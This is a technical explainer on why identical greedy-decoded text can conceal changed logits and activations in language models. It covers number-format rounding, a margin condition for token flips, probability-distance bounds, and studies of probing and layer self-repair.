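# Identical text at temperature zero: the differences in logits and activations it can hide, and how to measure them

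## What greedy decoding computes and what it throws away

A large language model takes a sequence of text fragments and scores every fragment that could come next. A second program, the decoder, picks one fragment based on those scores, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Many decoders pick partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring fragment, which researchers call greedy decoding. They favour it for experiments because the same prompt should then give the same answer, so that any change in the answer must come from a change in the prompt.

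That reasoning can fail in two ways. At each step, greedy decoding keeps only the highest-scoring token out of perhaps a hundred thousand, so a change to the prompt can shift nearly all the scores without changing the text. Rounding errors can also change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, so the text can differ for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

### One step, with numbers

The fragments are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The model turns every token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and a mechanism called attention lets the update use information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer,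 the model computes all its scores for the next token from the vector at the final position alone.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, work through this last stage with a model small enough to do by hand. The context is three tokens, "refund order please". Hidden vectors have two entries, and the vocabulary has four tokens, each standing for something a customer-support agent might do. The final hidden vector is h = (1.0, 0.5). Every vocabulary token has its own row of learned weights and a learned constant. For `lookup_order` the row is (2.0, 1.0) and the constant is zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same sum gives 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`. These raw scores are the logits. With the rows stacked into a matrix W and the constants into a vector b, the whole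 stage is

z = Wh + b.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the four tokens get 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Programming interfaces (APIs) usually report the natural logarithm of such a number, the logprob, which for `lookup_order` is about −0.45. A decoder that samples would write `lookup_order` some 64 times in a hundred. A greedy decoder writes it every time.

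Temperature divides every logit before the exponential, which stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. The leading token in the example has probability 0.453 at T = 2, 0.869 at T = 0.5, and about 0.99999 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so temperature zero has meaning only as a limit. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves onto the largest logit. If several logits share the maximum, they stay equal at every temperature, so the limit splits the probability evenly between them, as Hydari and Iqbal point out in a footnote. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states the limit as a theorem but is not quite right about ties, because it gives all the probability to the lowest-numbered of the tied tokens.

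Software can't divide logits by a temperature of zero, so it usually treats that setting as a special case and returns the position of the largest logit, typically the lowest-numbered one in a tie. Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes greedy decoding as sampling from the single most probable token, where temperature doesn't matter.

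Greedy decoding keeps only the identity of the token with the largest logit. Suppose the logit of `lookup_order` fell from 2.5 to 1.4 while the others stayed the same. Its probability at T = 1 would drop from 0.637 to 0.369, with `escalate_case` close behind at 0.351. The margin, which is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, would shrink from 1.15 to 0.05. The greedy decoder would still write `lookup_order`, so the output would not show the change. The loss is larger in a real model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, produces 152,064 logits at each step. Identifying one token out of that many takes about 17 bits, whereas storing all the logits at 16 bits each takes about 2.4 million bits.

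Greedy decoding then appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes the next step from the longer sequence. Once two runs have produced different tokens, their contexts differ, so comparing their logits position by position no longer isolates whatever first made the runs differ.

### Rounded numbers

A computer stores each of these quantities in a fixed number of bits. The floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign, a few store the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest store the mantissa, which holds the digits. If a result needs more digits than the mantissa can hold, the computer rounds it to a neighbouring value that fits. Language models mostly run in one of three formats.

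| Format | Total bits | Stored mantissa bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 1 to 2 | The same gap from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |

BF16 uses more bits for the exponent and fewer for the fraction than FP16, so it covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1.

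The last column of the table matters most for greedy decoding. A logit near 20 held in BF16 can be 20.0 or 20.125 but nothing in between, so two tokens whose logits would be 20.01 and 20.05 in exact arithmetic come out tied. The token the user sees then depends on the tie-breaking rule. Exact ties often occur where runs disagree. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and in FP16 on 100 school mathematics problems and got different text on 59 of them. In 30 of those 59 cases, the two leading BF16 logits were exactly equal at the step where they measured the margin.

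Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which serving software may change based on the hardware or the other requests it is processing.

### Four things "the same output" can mean

Take two runs of the same weights, at a step where both have so far written the same tokens. Someone who calls their output the same could mean that the next token is the same, that the probability distribution over all tokens is the same, that the logits agree in every stored bit, or that the activations agree at every layer. For one step these stand in a chain:

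same activations → bit-identical logits → same distribution → same greedy token.

The first arrow requires both runs to compute the final projection with the same program in the same number format. Du and colleagues tested a fix that recomputes only the projection in FP32 from the unchanged final hidden vector, and this alone can change which token ranks first. The last arrow requires both decoders to break ties the same way. Under these conditions, each arrow holds from left to right but not in reverse, and if the chain holds at every decoding step, the full texts match.

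Runs commonly produce identical text with different probabilities. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used several programs that load the same weights and recorded all 152,064 logits for the first token of each answer. Between an FP32 run and a BF16 run, the largest logit change on each question averaged 0.257. The top token was still the same on 491 of the 500 questions, since it cannot change while the logits shift relative to one another by less than the margin between the top two. Yuan and colleagues ran the same prompts under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. They measured how much the top token's probability varied across runs before any two answers diverged, while the text was still identical in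 every run.

Different logits can also produce the same distribution. Adding 3 to all four of the support agent's logits makes them 5.5, 4.35, 4.0 and 2.0. This multiplies every exponential and their sum in the denominator by e³, so the probabilities don't change. Wu and Xu rely on this when they measure a logit difference by its range over the vocabulary, which makes a uniform shift count as zero. Losing information about a uniform shift doesn't matter to an experimenter, because the shift has no effect on what any decoder does at any temperature.

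Identical logits do not guarantee identical activations either. Most current models rescale the last vector to a standard size just before projecting it to logits, so a vector and its double give practically the same logits. Quite different activations in earlier layers could also, in principle, produce the same final vector. Rounding can also make two nearby vectors identical.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer, randomly initialised and trained by gradient descent, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position with probability one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so they also compared the stored hidden states for about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In one test, they took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each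 with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next token was always "dog". In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest hidden states were still 6.2 apart, and the threshold for calling them equal was one millionth.

An experimenter who adds a sentence to a prompt can therefore assume that the activations changed. The probabilities will have changed too, though sometimes only very slightly, because the projection ordinarily keeps distinct vectors distinct. Detecting a change thus shows little. The size of the change and whether it favours one answer over another are informative, but greedy text is a very poor measure of both.

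### Two errors

Many experiments have access only to a model's text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) notes that many APIs do not expose log-probabilities, which pushes evaluators towards using generated text. Relying on text alone can easily lead to two mistakes, and an invented experiment illustrates each.

An experimental change can have a large effect on a model's logits without changing the text, so identical text does not prove that the change had no effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tailors legal answers to the person asking. She shows it a clause from a lease and asks whether the tenant may leave early, yes or no. She then repeats the question with one sentence added: "The person asking is the landlord." The model writes "Yes" both times, and she reports that it does not tailor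 its answers. In the first run, the logits were 6.0 for "Yes" and 3.0 for "No", which gave "Yes" 95% of the two answers' combined probability. In the second run, they were 4.7 and 4.5, which gave it 55%. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, fell from 3.0 to 0.2. The added sentence had a large effect, but the text stayed the same because "Yes" still had the higher logit. The same shift would have changed the answer to "No" on a clause where the log-odds started between 0 and 2.8.

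Prompts can leave such traces even in seemingly unrelated text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a system prompt to give a model a favourite animal, then had the model write ordinary-looking sequences of numbers. An automated search for the prompt that best explained the numbers found one naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The model was sampling rather than decoding greedily, so the shifted probabilities could affect the text across 10,000 samples. A single greedy answer doesn't provide this evidence.

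The second mistake is to read different text as proof that the change had an effect. The same researcher tries an ambiguous clause. Before rounding, the logits for "Yes" and "No" are 20.07 and 20.05 without the added sentence, and 20.06 and 20.04 with it. The log-odds are 0.02 in both runs, so the added sentence favours neither answer. But the server stores logits in BF16, which rounds the first pair to 20.125 and 20.0, giving "Yes". It rounds both logits in the second pair to 20.0, and the server breaks the tie by token number, giving "No". She reports that the model changes its legal opinion for landlords. But she could have got "No" from the original prompt at a busier hour, if a different order of addition had lowered both logits by the same hundredth.

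Actual runs come nearly that close. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two BF16 answers to the same question diverged, with only the computing set-up changed. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Repeating each condition a few times on one machine does not by itself show that the condition caused a difference in the text. Du and colleagues found that repeated runs within one number format were identical to the last bit, yet switching between BF16 and FP16 changed the text on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. A researcher who ran two conditions on differently configured servers would see stable answers within each condition and a clear difference between them. Different text also doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HumanEval, a set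 of programming problems, the two formats gave the same text on only 26.2% of problems, but the programs agreed on passing or failing their tests on 97.6%.

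## How far logits can move while the text stays the same

In the lease example, the added sentence lowered the logit of "Yes" by 1.3 and raised the logit of "No" by 1.5. "No" gained 2.8 on "Yes", but it had started 3.0 behind, so the answer stayed the same. In general, the text cannot change if, at every step, each other token gains less on the chosen token than it started behind. The size of the logit difference also limits how far the probabilities can move.

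### The margin condition

Let z be the logits in the first run and ε the logit difference, so that the second run has logits z + ε. Let a be the token with the largest logit in the first run. Another token v overtakes it exactly when

εᵥ − εₐ > zₐ − zᵥ.

The left side is the amount v gains on a, and the right side is the lead a had over v. Ignoring ties, the greedy token changes if and only if some token v in the vocabulary satisfies this inequality. Du and colleagues state the result in this form and note that it only rearranges the definition.

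Applying the exact test takes every logit from both runs, but two summary numbers are often enough. No token can gain more on another than the largest entry of ε minus the smallest, which is the span. The lead of a over any rival is at least its lead over the runner-up, which is the margin. So if

span(ε) < margin,

no token can catch up with a, and a greedy decoder writes the same token in both runs. Wu and Xu prove this as a lemma. It holds whatever made the logits differ, be it rounding or a new sentence in the prompt. For a whole answer, the condition has to hold at every step. If it holds at the first step, both runs write the same first token, and the argument repeats for the second. A single step with a small margin is enough to lose the guarantee.

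Many measurements give the largest absolute entry of ε instead of the span. The span is at most twice that entry, so the token is also guaranteed to stay the same if the largest entry is below half the margin. This guarantee is weaker because a uniform shift of all the logits affects the largest entry but not the span.

The guarantee never applies when the top two logits are exactly equal, because the margin is then zero. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. With logits in BF16, the top two were exactly equal in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and the text.

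The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the support agent example, `lookup_order` led with a logit of 2.5, the margin was 1.15 and `deny_request` came last at −1.0. If the logit of `deny_request` rises by 3 and the others don't change, the span is 3, far above the margin. But `deny_request` only reaches 2.0, so the decoder still writes `lookup_order`. The span would also be 3 if only the logit of `lookup_order` rose by 3, which would increase the margin.

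Both situations are common in real models. The largest and smallest entries of ε usually belong to tokens that had no chance of coming first, and Du and colleagues found that they rarely belong to the two leading candidates. Felicio looked at steps where the leading tokens were close and found that compression narrowed the margin about as often as it widened it (the median share of narrowing shifts was 50.4%).

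Still, this is the best possible condition that uses only the span and the margin. Whenever the span exceeds the margin, some logit difference with that span changes the token, such as one that lowers the highest logit by half the span and raises the second-highest by the same amount.

### How much the probabilities can change

The margin condition is only about which token comes first. Two standard distances describe what happens to the whole distribution. Total variation is half the summed absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, for example all the tokens that could open a refusal. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. Wu and Xu bound both by the span:

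total variation ≤ tanh(span / 4T)

KL divergence ≤ span² / 8T².

For the first bound, collect all the tokens whose probability rises. Suppose they have combined probability P in the first run and Q in the second, so that total variation is Q − P. Adding ε to the logits multiplies the weight of each token v by exp(εᵥ/T) before the softmax rescales the total to 1. These multipliers differ from one another by at most a factor of exp(span/T), so the odds of the group can grow by at most that factor:

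Q / (1 − Q) ≤ exp(span/T) × P / (1 − P).

For a fixed growth in the odds, the difference Q − P is largest when the group's probability starts as far below one half as it ends above it. This gives a bound of tanh(span/4T). Two tokens that swap probabilities reach the bound exactly, so no smaller function of the span is a valid bound.

The proof of the second bound moves the logits gradually from z to z + ε. Let Var(t) be the variance of ε/T over tokens drawn from the distribution at z + tε. The KL divergence is then the integral of (1 − t) × Var(t) from t = 0 to t = 1. Because ε/T lies within an interval of length span/T, its variance is at most (span/T)²/4. The integral of 1 − t is 1/2, so the KL divergence is at most (span/T)²/8.

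Similar inequalities exist outside language modelling. The span divided by T is the Hilbert distance between the two distributions. Cohen and Fausti (2023) derive a sharp bound on total variation from this distance in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. The square of a range divided by eight also appears in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020), a paper on differential privacy, the theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data.

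In these formulas, T is the temperature at which the researcher computes the probabilities, usually 1, even though the decoder runs at temperature zero. As T approaches zero, the first bound approaches 1 and the second grows without limit, so neither would rule anything out.

Felicio proves that the greedy token cannot change if the total variation is less than half the gap between the probabilities of the original top two tokens. For a different token to take the top spot, the drop in the old top token's probability and the rise in the new one's must together cover at least that gap, and neither change can exceed the total variation. Felicio checked 2.76 million positions where the top token had changed, and the total variation was at least half the gap at every one.

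An unchanged token puts almost no limit on the total variation between the two runs' next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of two tokens, total variation must stay below one half for the top token to remain the same. With 100,000 tokens, the top token's probability could fall from nearly 1 to just above one in 100,000, with all the others just below it. Total variation would then be about 0.99999, and greedy decoding would still choose the same token. No real experiment would produce such a case, but we can't rule it out from the text alone.

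### A two-token example

Suppose only two tokens matter and the top token's margin falls from 4.0 to 0.1 between two runs. The second token's logit has risen by 3.9 relative to the top token's, so the span is 3.9. This is less than the original margin of 4.0, so the margin condition holds and greedy decoding picks the same token in both runs.

At T = 1, a decoder would sample the leading token with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4.0)), or 98.2%, in the first run and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or 52.5%, in the second. It would sample the runner-up 1.8% of the time in the first run and 47.5% of the time in the second.

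| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the leader | 98.2% | 52.5% |
| Probability of the runner-up | 1.8% | 47.5% |
| Greedy token | the leader | the leader |

The total variation is 0.982 − 0.525 = 0.457, and the bound is tanh(3.9/4) = 0.751. The KL divergence is

0.982 × ln(0.982/0.525) + 0.018 × ln(0.018/0.475) = 0.556,

while its bound is 3.9²/8 = 1.90. Both values are well inside their limits. The same span would have produced the full 0.751 if the leader had begun 1.95 ahead and ended 1.95 behind, falling from 87.5% to 12.5%, but then the text would have changed. Felicio's inequality also agrees with the result. The two probabilities began 0.964 apart, so a change of token would have needed a total variation of at least 0.482.

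The effect compounds over a longer answer. If a greedy answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.99 given the tokens before it, sampling at T = 1 produces exactly that answer with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each of the same tokens has probability 0.60 in a second condition, the greedy text is identical, because the other tokens share only 0.40 at each step. But the chance of sampling that text is now 0.60²⁰, which is about 0.004%, or one in about 27,000.

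The summed logprobs of the 20 tokens are −0.2 in the first condition and −10.2 in the second, so recording them would reveal the difference. In the second condition, a sampling decoder would diverge from the greedy text after two or three tokens on average. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same calculation with a probability of 0.45 per token, which over 20 tokens comes to about one in nine million. Some of the alternative wordings would mean the same thing, so these figures measure how much probability the model assigns to one string, and a change in meaning could be much smaller.

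### Nine ways of running one model

Wu and Xu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 TruthfulQA questions under nine configurations. The prompts were in the model's chat format, with a median length of 40 tokens and a maximum of 78, and they computed the first-token probabilities at T = 1. Weights and input tokens were the same throughout, so only the computation could cause a difference.

The reference configuration used FP32 in Hugging Face Transformers, a library common in research. The others varied four things:

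- **Number format.** Wu and Xu tried FP16, BF16, and BF16 with weights first rounded to FP8, an eight-bit format with only three mantissa bits.
- **Engine.** They compared Transformers with vLLM, an engine built to serve many requests quickly.
- **Attention.** A fused implementation keeps intermediate values in FP32 while it computes attention. An unfused one rounds them to the working format along the way.
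- **Batch size.** vLLM processed the prompts either one at a time or 50 together, which can change the order in which the processor adds numbers.

The table compares pairs of configurations that differ in one respect. For each prompt, the "largest logit change" is the largest absolute entry of ε over all 152,064 tokens, and the table gives its mean over the 500 prompts.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Mean largest logit change | Mean total variation | Flips in 500 prompts |
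|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 | Transformers, fused | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 3 |
| FP32 to BF16 | Transformers, fused | 0.257 | 0.0101 | 9 |
| BF16 to FP8 weights | Transformers, fused | 0.991 | 0.0365 | 18 |
| Transformers to vLLM | BF16, one prompt at a time | 0.277 | 0.0116 | 5 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50 | vLLM, BF16 | 0.278 | 0.0110 | 5 |
| Unfused to fused attention | Transformers, FP32 | 0.00006 | 0.000003 | 0 |
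| Unfused to fused attention | Transformers, BF16 | 2.08 | 0.0718 | 40 |

When Wu and Xu reran the first 25 prompts, every configuration reproduced its own logits exactly, so these differences were not random fluctuation. However, the two engines they compared also ran on different versions of PyTorch, the library that supplies the engines' basic operations.

BF16 moved the logits about eight times as far from the FP32 reference as FP16 did. FP16 has three more mantissa bits, which makes its rounding errors 2³ = 8 times smaller. The mean KL divergence was 50 to 70 times larger for BF16. KL divergence grows with the square of a small logit difference, so the expected ratio is about 8² = 64. Even with the format fixed at BF16, changing the engine or the batch size moved the logits about as much as switching from FP32 to BF16 had.

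The choice of attention implementation made practically no difference in FP32 but a large one in BF16, where the unfused version rounds the whole attention matrix between two multiplications. The unfused BF16 version's logits differed from the FP32 reference by as much as 14.35, and the total variation reached 0.93 on one prompt.

### Where the flips fell

Across the 500 prompts, the median margin in the FP32 reference was 2.31. A tenth of the prompts had margins below 0.35, and a tenth had margins above 7.16. Wu and Xu compared every other configuration with this reference and grouped the flips by margin.

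In the five FP16 and BF16 configurations with fused attention, flips occurred only among the 39 prompts with margins below 0.25. The two FP16 configurations each flipped 3 of these prompts, and the three BF16 configurations flipped 6, 7 and 9. None of the five changed a token on the other 461 prompts, including 23 with margins between 0.25 and 0.5, where the typical BF16 logit change was often too large for the margin condition to guarantee the same token.

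The idea that answers change mainly where two options have similar probabilities is older than this experiment. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) used the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers to explain why compressed models change some of their benchmark answers.

The logits also changed on prompts where the token stayed the same. Wu and Xu counted the prompts on which the logprob of a sampled token changed by more than 0.05 on average, which is roughly a 5% change in its probability. In the three BF16 configurations with fused attention, 47 to 57 of the 500 prompts exceeded this threshold. Of these, 30 to 36 had margins of at least 0.5, and the token stayed the same on all of those.

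Rounding the weights to FP8 makes the contrast larger. Measured against the FP32 reference, 234 prompts exceeded the threshold but only 22 changed their greedy token, so at least 212 prompts had the same first token but a noticeably different distribution. There were also more changes among the tokens just below the top than to the top token itself. Of the reference's 2,500 top-five tokens (five for each of the 500 prompts), the FP8 configuration replaced 112 and the BF16 configuration in Transformers replaced 35, while the greedy token changed on 22 and 9 prompts respectively.

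Du and colleagues found the same thing when they traced TinyLlama's calculations in BF16 and FP16 on school mathematics problems. The Euclidean distance between the two logit vectors averaged 4.93 on prompts where the texts diverged and 5.56 on prompts where they agreed, so on average the logits moved slightly further when the text stayed the same. The two groups differed far more in the margin, which averaged 0.04 on the diverging prompts and 5.73 on the others.

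Two configurations in Wu and Xu's experiment flipped tokens at larger margins. With FP8 weights, flips occurred on 15 of the 39 prompts with margins below 0.25, 4 of the 23 between 0.25 and 0.5, 3 of the 62 between 0.5 and 1, and none of the 376 with larger margins. Unfused BF16 attention flipped tokens on 10 of those 376 prompts. Both results are consistent with the margin condition, since these two configurations also had the largest logit differences. They do show that 0.25 is not a general safety threshold, because the margin needed to prevent a flip depends on how far the particular change moves the logits.

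The same margins can be used to estimate the effect of changes other than rounding. If adding a sentence to these prompts produced a logit difference with a span of 2.3, the odds of one token against another could change by a factor of ten. But the first greedy token could not change on half of the prompts, because their margins were larger than 2.3, so an experimenter who looked only at that token would see no effect on them. A later token might still change if its margin were small.

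### How loose the bounds are

Wu and Xu found no violations of the total-variation and KL bounds in 7,000 comparisons across 14 pairs of configurations. Since the bounds are theorems, this mainly confirms that the measurements were sound. More usefully, they found that the mean total variation was only about 7% of the simpler bound, which is half the largest logit change at T = 1. The bound is loose because most of the probability is on a few tokens, while the largest of the 152,064 logit changes is usually on a token the model would almost never write.

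A small span therefore means that the probabilities barely changed, but they may barely change even when the span is large. The FP8 configuration's largest logit change from the reference averaged 0.974, while its total variation averaged 0.036, so treating the logit change as the size of the effect on the probabilities would badly overstate it. For this reason, Wu and Xu recommend setting limits directly on total variation and KL divergence. Which distance best predicts the number of flips depends on how the changes are spread over the tokens.

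### How far the measurements reach

The experiment covers one model, one type of GPU and the first token of answers to short questions. The first token may be an unusual position, because many openings can lead to the same content.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, examined far more positions in a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran passages in FP16, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the leading logits at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 of them, all among the 1,405 positions with a margin below 0.05. Running the passages alone a second time changed no top tokens. Wu and Xu's grouping suggests a limit of 0.25, five times higher, partly because they did not divide the prompts below 0.25 any further.

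They also ran the comparison in three formats on one GPU. There were no flips in FP32, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16. The smallest non-zero change in a margin was exactly eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, in line with Wu and Xu's ratio for the logits. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the margins did not change at all, because rounding removed differences smaller than one step of the format. The distribution can still change when the margin doesn't, because the other logits can move.

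Du and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a different first token in BF16 and FP16 on 100% of their prompts, which conflicts sharply with Wu and Xu's results for the same model. In Wu and Xu's Transformers runs, FP16 differed from FP32 on 3 of the 500 prompts and BF16 differed from FP32 on 9, so FP16 and BF16 could have differed from each other on at most 12.

Du and colleagues suspect that training left this model numerically unstable in 16-bit arithmetic. Unstable weights can't fully explain the breakdown, though, because Wu and Xu loaded the same model and didn't see it. The two teams used different prompts, and their software may have handled the model's extreme values differently. Until someone runs both set-ups side by side, we only know that the low flip rates in Wu and Xu's table hold for their configurations and prompts. Another installation of the same model could behave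 quite differently.

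## Differences in internal activations that the text does not show

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its activation at each layer for each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers. For a 100-token prompt, the model computes 3,200 of these vectors, or about 13 million numbers, and projects only one vector to get the logits for the next token. Two runs can differ in the other vectors and still produce the same text.

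Different models can likewise reach similar probabilities in different ways. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) found that the final-layer probabilities of two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, correlated at 0.92 on a set of sentence completions. In GPT-2 the probabilities of likely words changed sharply between the last two layers, while in Pythia they rose gradually.

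Each layer updates a vector by adding something to it. If xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i, the vector that leaves it is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the layer's contribution. Part of the contribution comes from attention and part from an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. A difference in this stream can leave the next token the same for three reasons, which have different consequences for the logits.

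| Why the next token stays the same | Logits at this step | Logits at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| The difference has little effect on the final projection | Change, though often only slightly | May change more |
| Later layers compensate for the difference | Stay the same only if the compensation is complete | May change |
| The difference acts only at later positions | Stay the same, or nearly | Change |

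### A small effect on the final projection

Suppose the final vector changes by d between two runs. Leaving aside the rescaling before the projection, each token's logit changes by the dot product of d with that token's row of weights, w. The lead of token a over token b therefore changes by

(wₐ − w_b) · d.

This can be close to zero even when d is long, if d is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two rows. Suppose the support agent's final vector had a third entry, with a weight of 0.01 for `escalate_case` and zero for the other tokens. Raising that entry from 0 to 10 would make the vector nine times as long but raise the logit of `escalate_case` only from 1.35 to 1.45, still far below the 2.5 of `lookup_order`.

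The logits do change in this example. A real projection matrix has many more rows than columns (about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns in Llama-3.1-8B), so an activation change in any direction normally affects some logit, but often that of a token with no chance of having the highest logit.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in three models that take images and text. They showed each model computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes, some blurred or noisy, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They saved the hidden states and the largest logits for each answer. Then they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal numbers, and tested them on images not used in training. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

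| What the probe predicts | Chance level | "Yes" and "No" logits | 20 largest logits per answer | 30 to 40 logits | 500 to 600 logits | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question (accuracy) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its position on a 3×3 grid (accuracy) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Number of other objects (mean error) | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

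The "Yes" and "No" logits contained almost no information about any of these properties. Logits of less likely tokens contained much more, so an experimenter who saves only those two logits would miss most of the difference between two images that both get a "Yes". The colour result is partly trivial, because some questions named the colour. But no question mentioned the position or the number of other objects, and the hidden states contained more information about these than even several hundred logits did.

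### Compensation by later layers

To find out what a component of a model does, researchers often ablate it. They replace its output with something uninformative, such as zeros or its output on an unrelated prompt. If the component mattered, the logit of the correct token should fall.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing an attention layer often lowered the top token's logit by less than expected. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters unfinished factual statements, for instance about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts in turn. They also calculated each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the top token's logit through the final projection. Removing a layer should lower the logit by at least this amount, since later layers lose an input as well,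 but on most prompts and layers the logit fell by less.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before. Later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so practice at coping with missing parts does not explain the result.

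That study removed whole layers and used a single set of facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its ordinary training text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

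If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Many heads showed self-repair on average, but a small drop in the logit remained. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

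Some of the repair comes from the rescaling before the projection, which requires no change in any later layer. This step divides the final vector by a measure of its length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the shorter vector makes the rescaling 2% stronger. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the rescaling raises to 14.79. The logit therefore drops by 0.21, rather than the 0.5 predicted from the direct effect alone. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

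Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a pattern related to compensation in ordinary runs. This matters because ablation is a drastic change, and compensation might occur only in models damaged by it. They compared the directions of layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, which means that each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. Layers further apart showed no opposition. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

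To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that contribution. They then approximated the next layer by a linear function, which is accurate only for small changes. In some directions, the layer responded to a difference d by adding about −d, which cancels it. In others it added about 0.5d, which makes the difference about 1.5 times as large. Where neighbouring layers showed no opposition, most of the strongest directions passed through nearly unchanged.

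A large difference at one layer is weak evidence of a difference in the logits, because the next layer may remove it. A small change in the logits after an ablation doesn't show that the component was unimportant. The compensation in these experiments was usually partial, so many changes that don't alter the greedy text would still show up in the logits.

### Effects at later positions

In each layer, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the activation at each position. When the model processes a later position, it compares that position with the stored keys to decide how much weight each earlier position gets, then adds up the values using those weights. An activation that has almost no influence on the next token can therefore have a large influence on a token fifty steps later.

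Suppose a system prompt contains a password, with an instruction to give it only to someone who names a particular employee. A user asks for the capital of France. The model writes "Paris" whatever the password is, and the logits for "Paris" may hardly depend on it. But the keys and values computed from the password stay in memory, and if the user then names the employee, the model's reply depends on them.

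A difference in activations can affect later positions even if a later layer cancels it at the original position. For example, if layer 10 adds a difference and layer 11 cancels it, layer 11's attention has already computed keys and values from the uncancelled vector, and later positions can use them.

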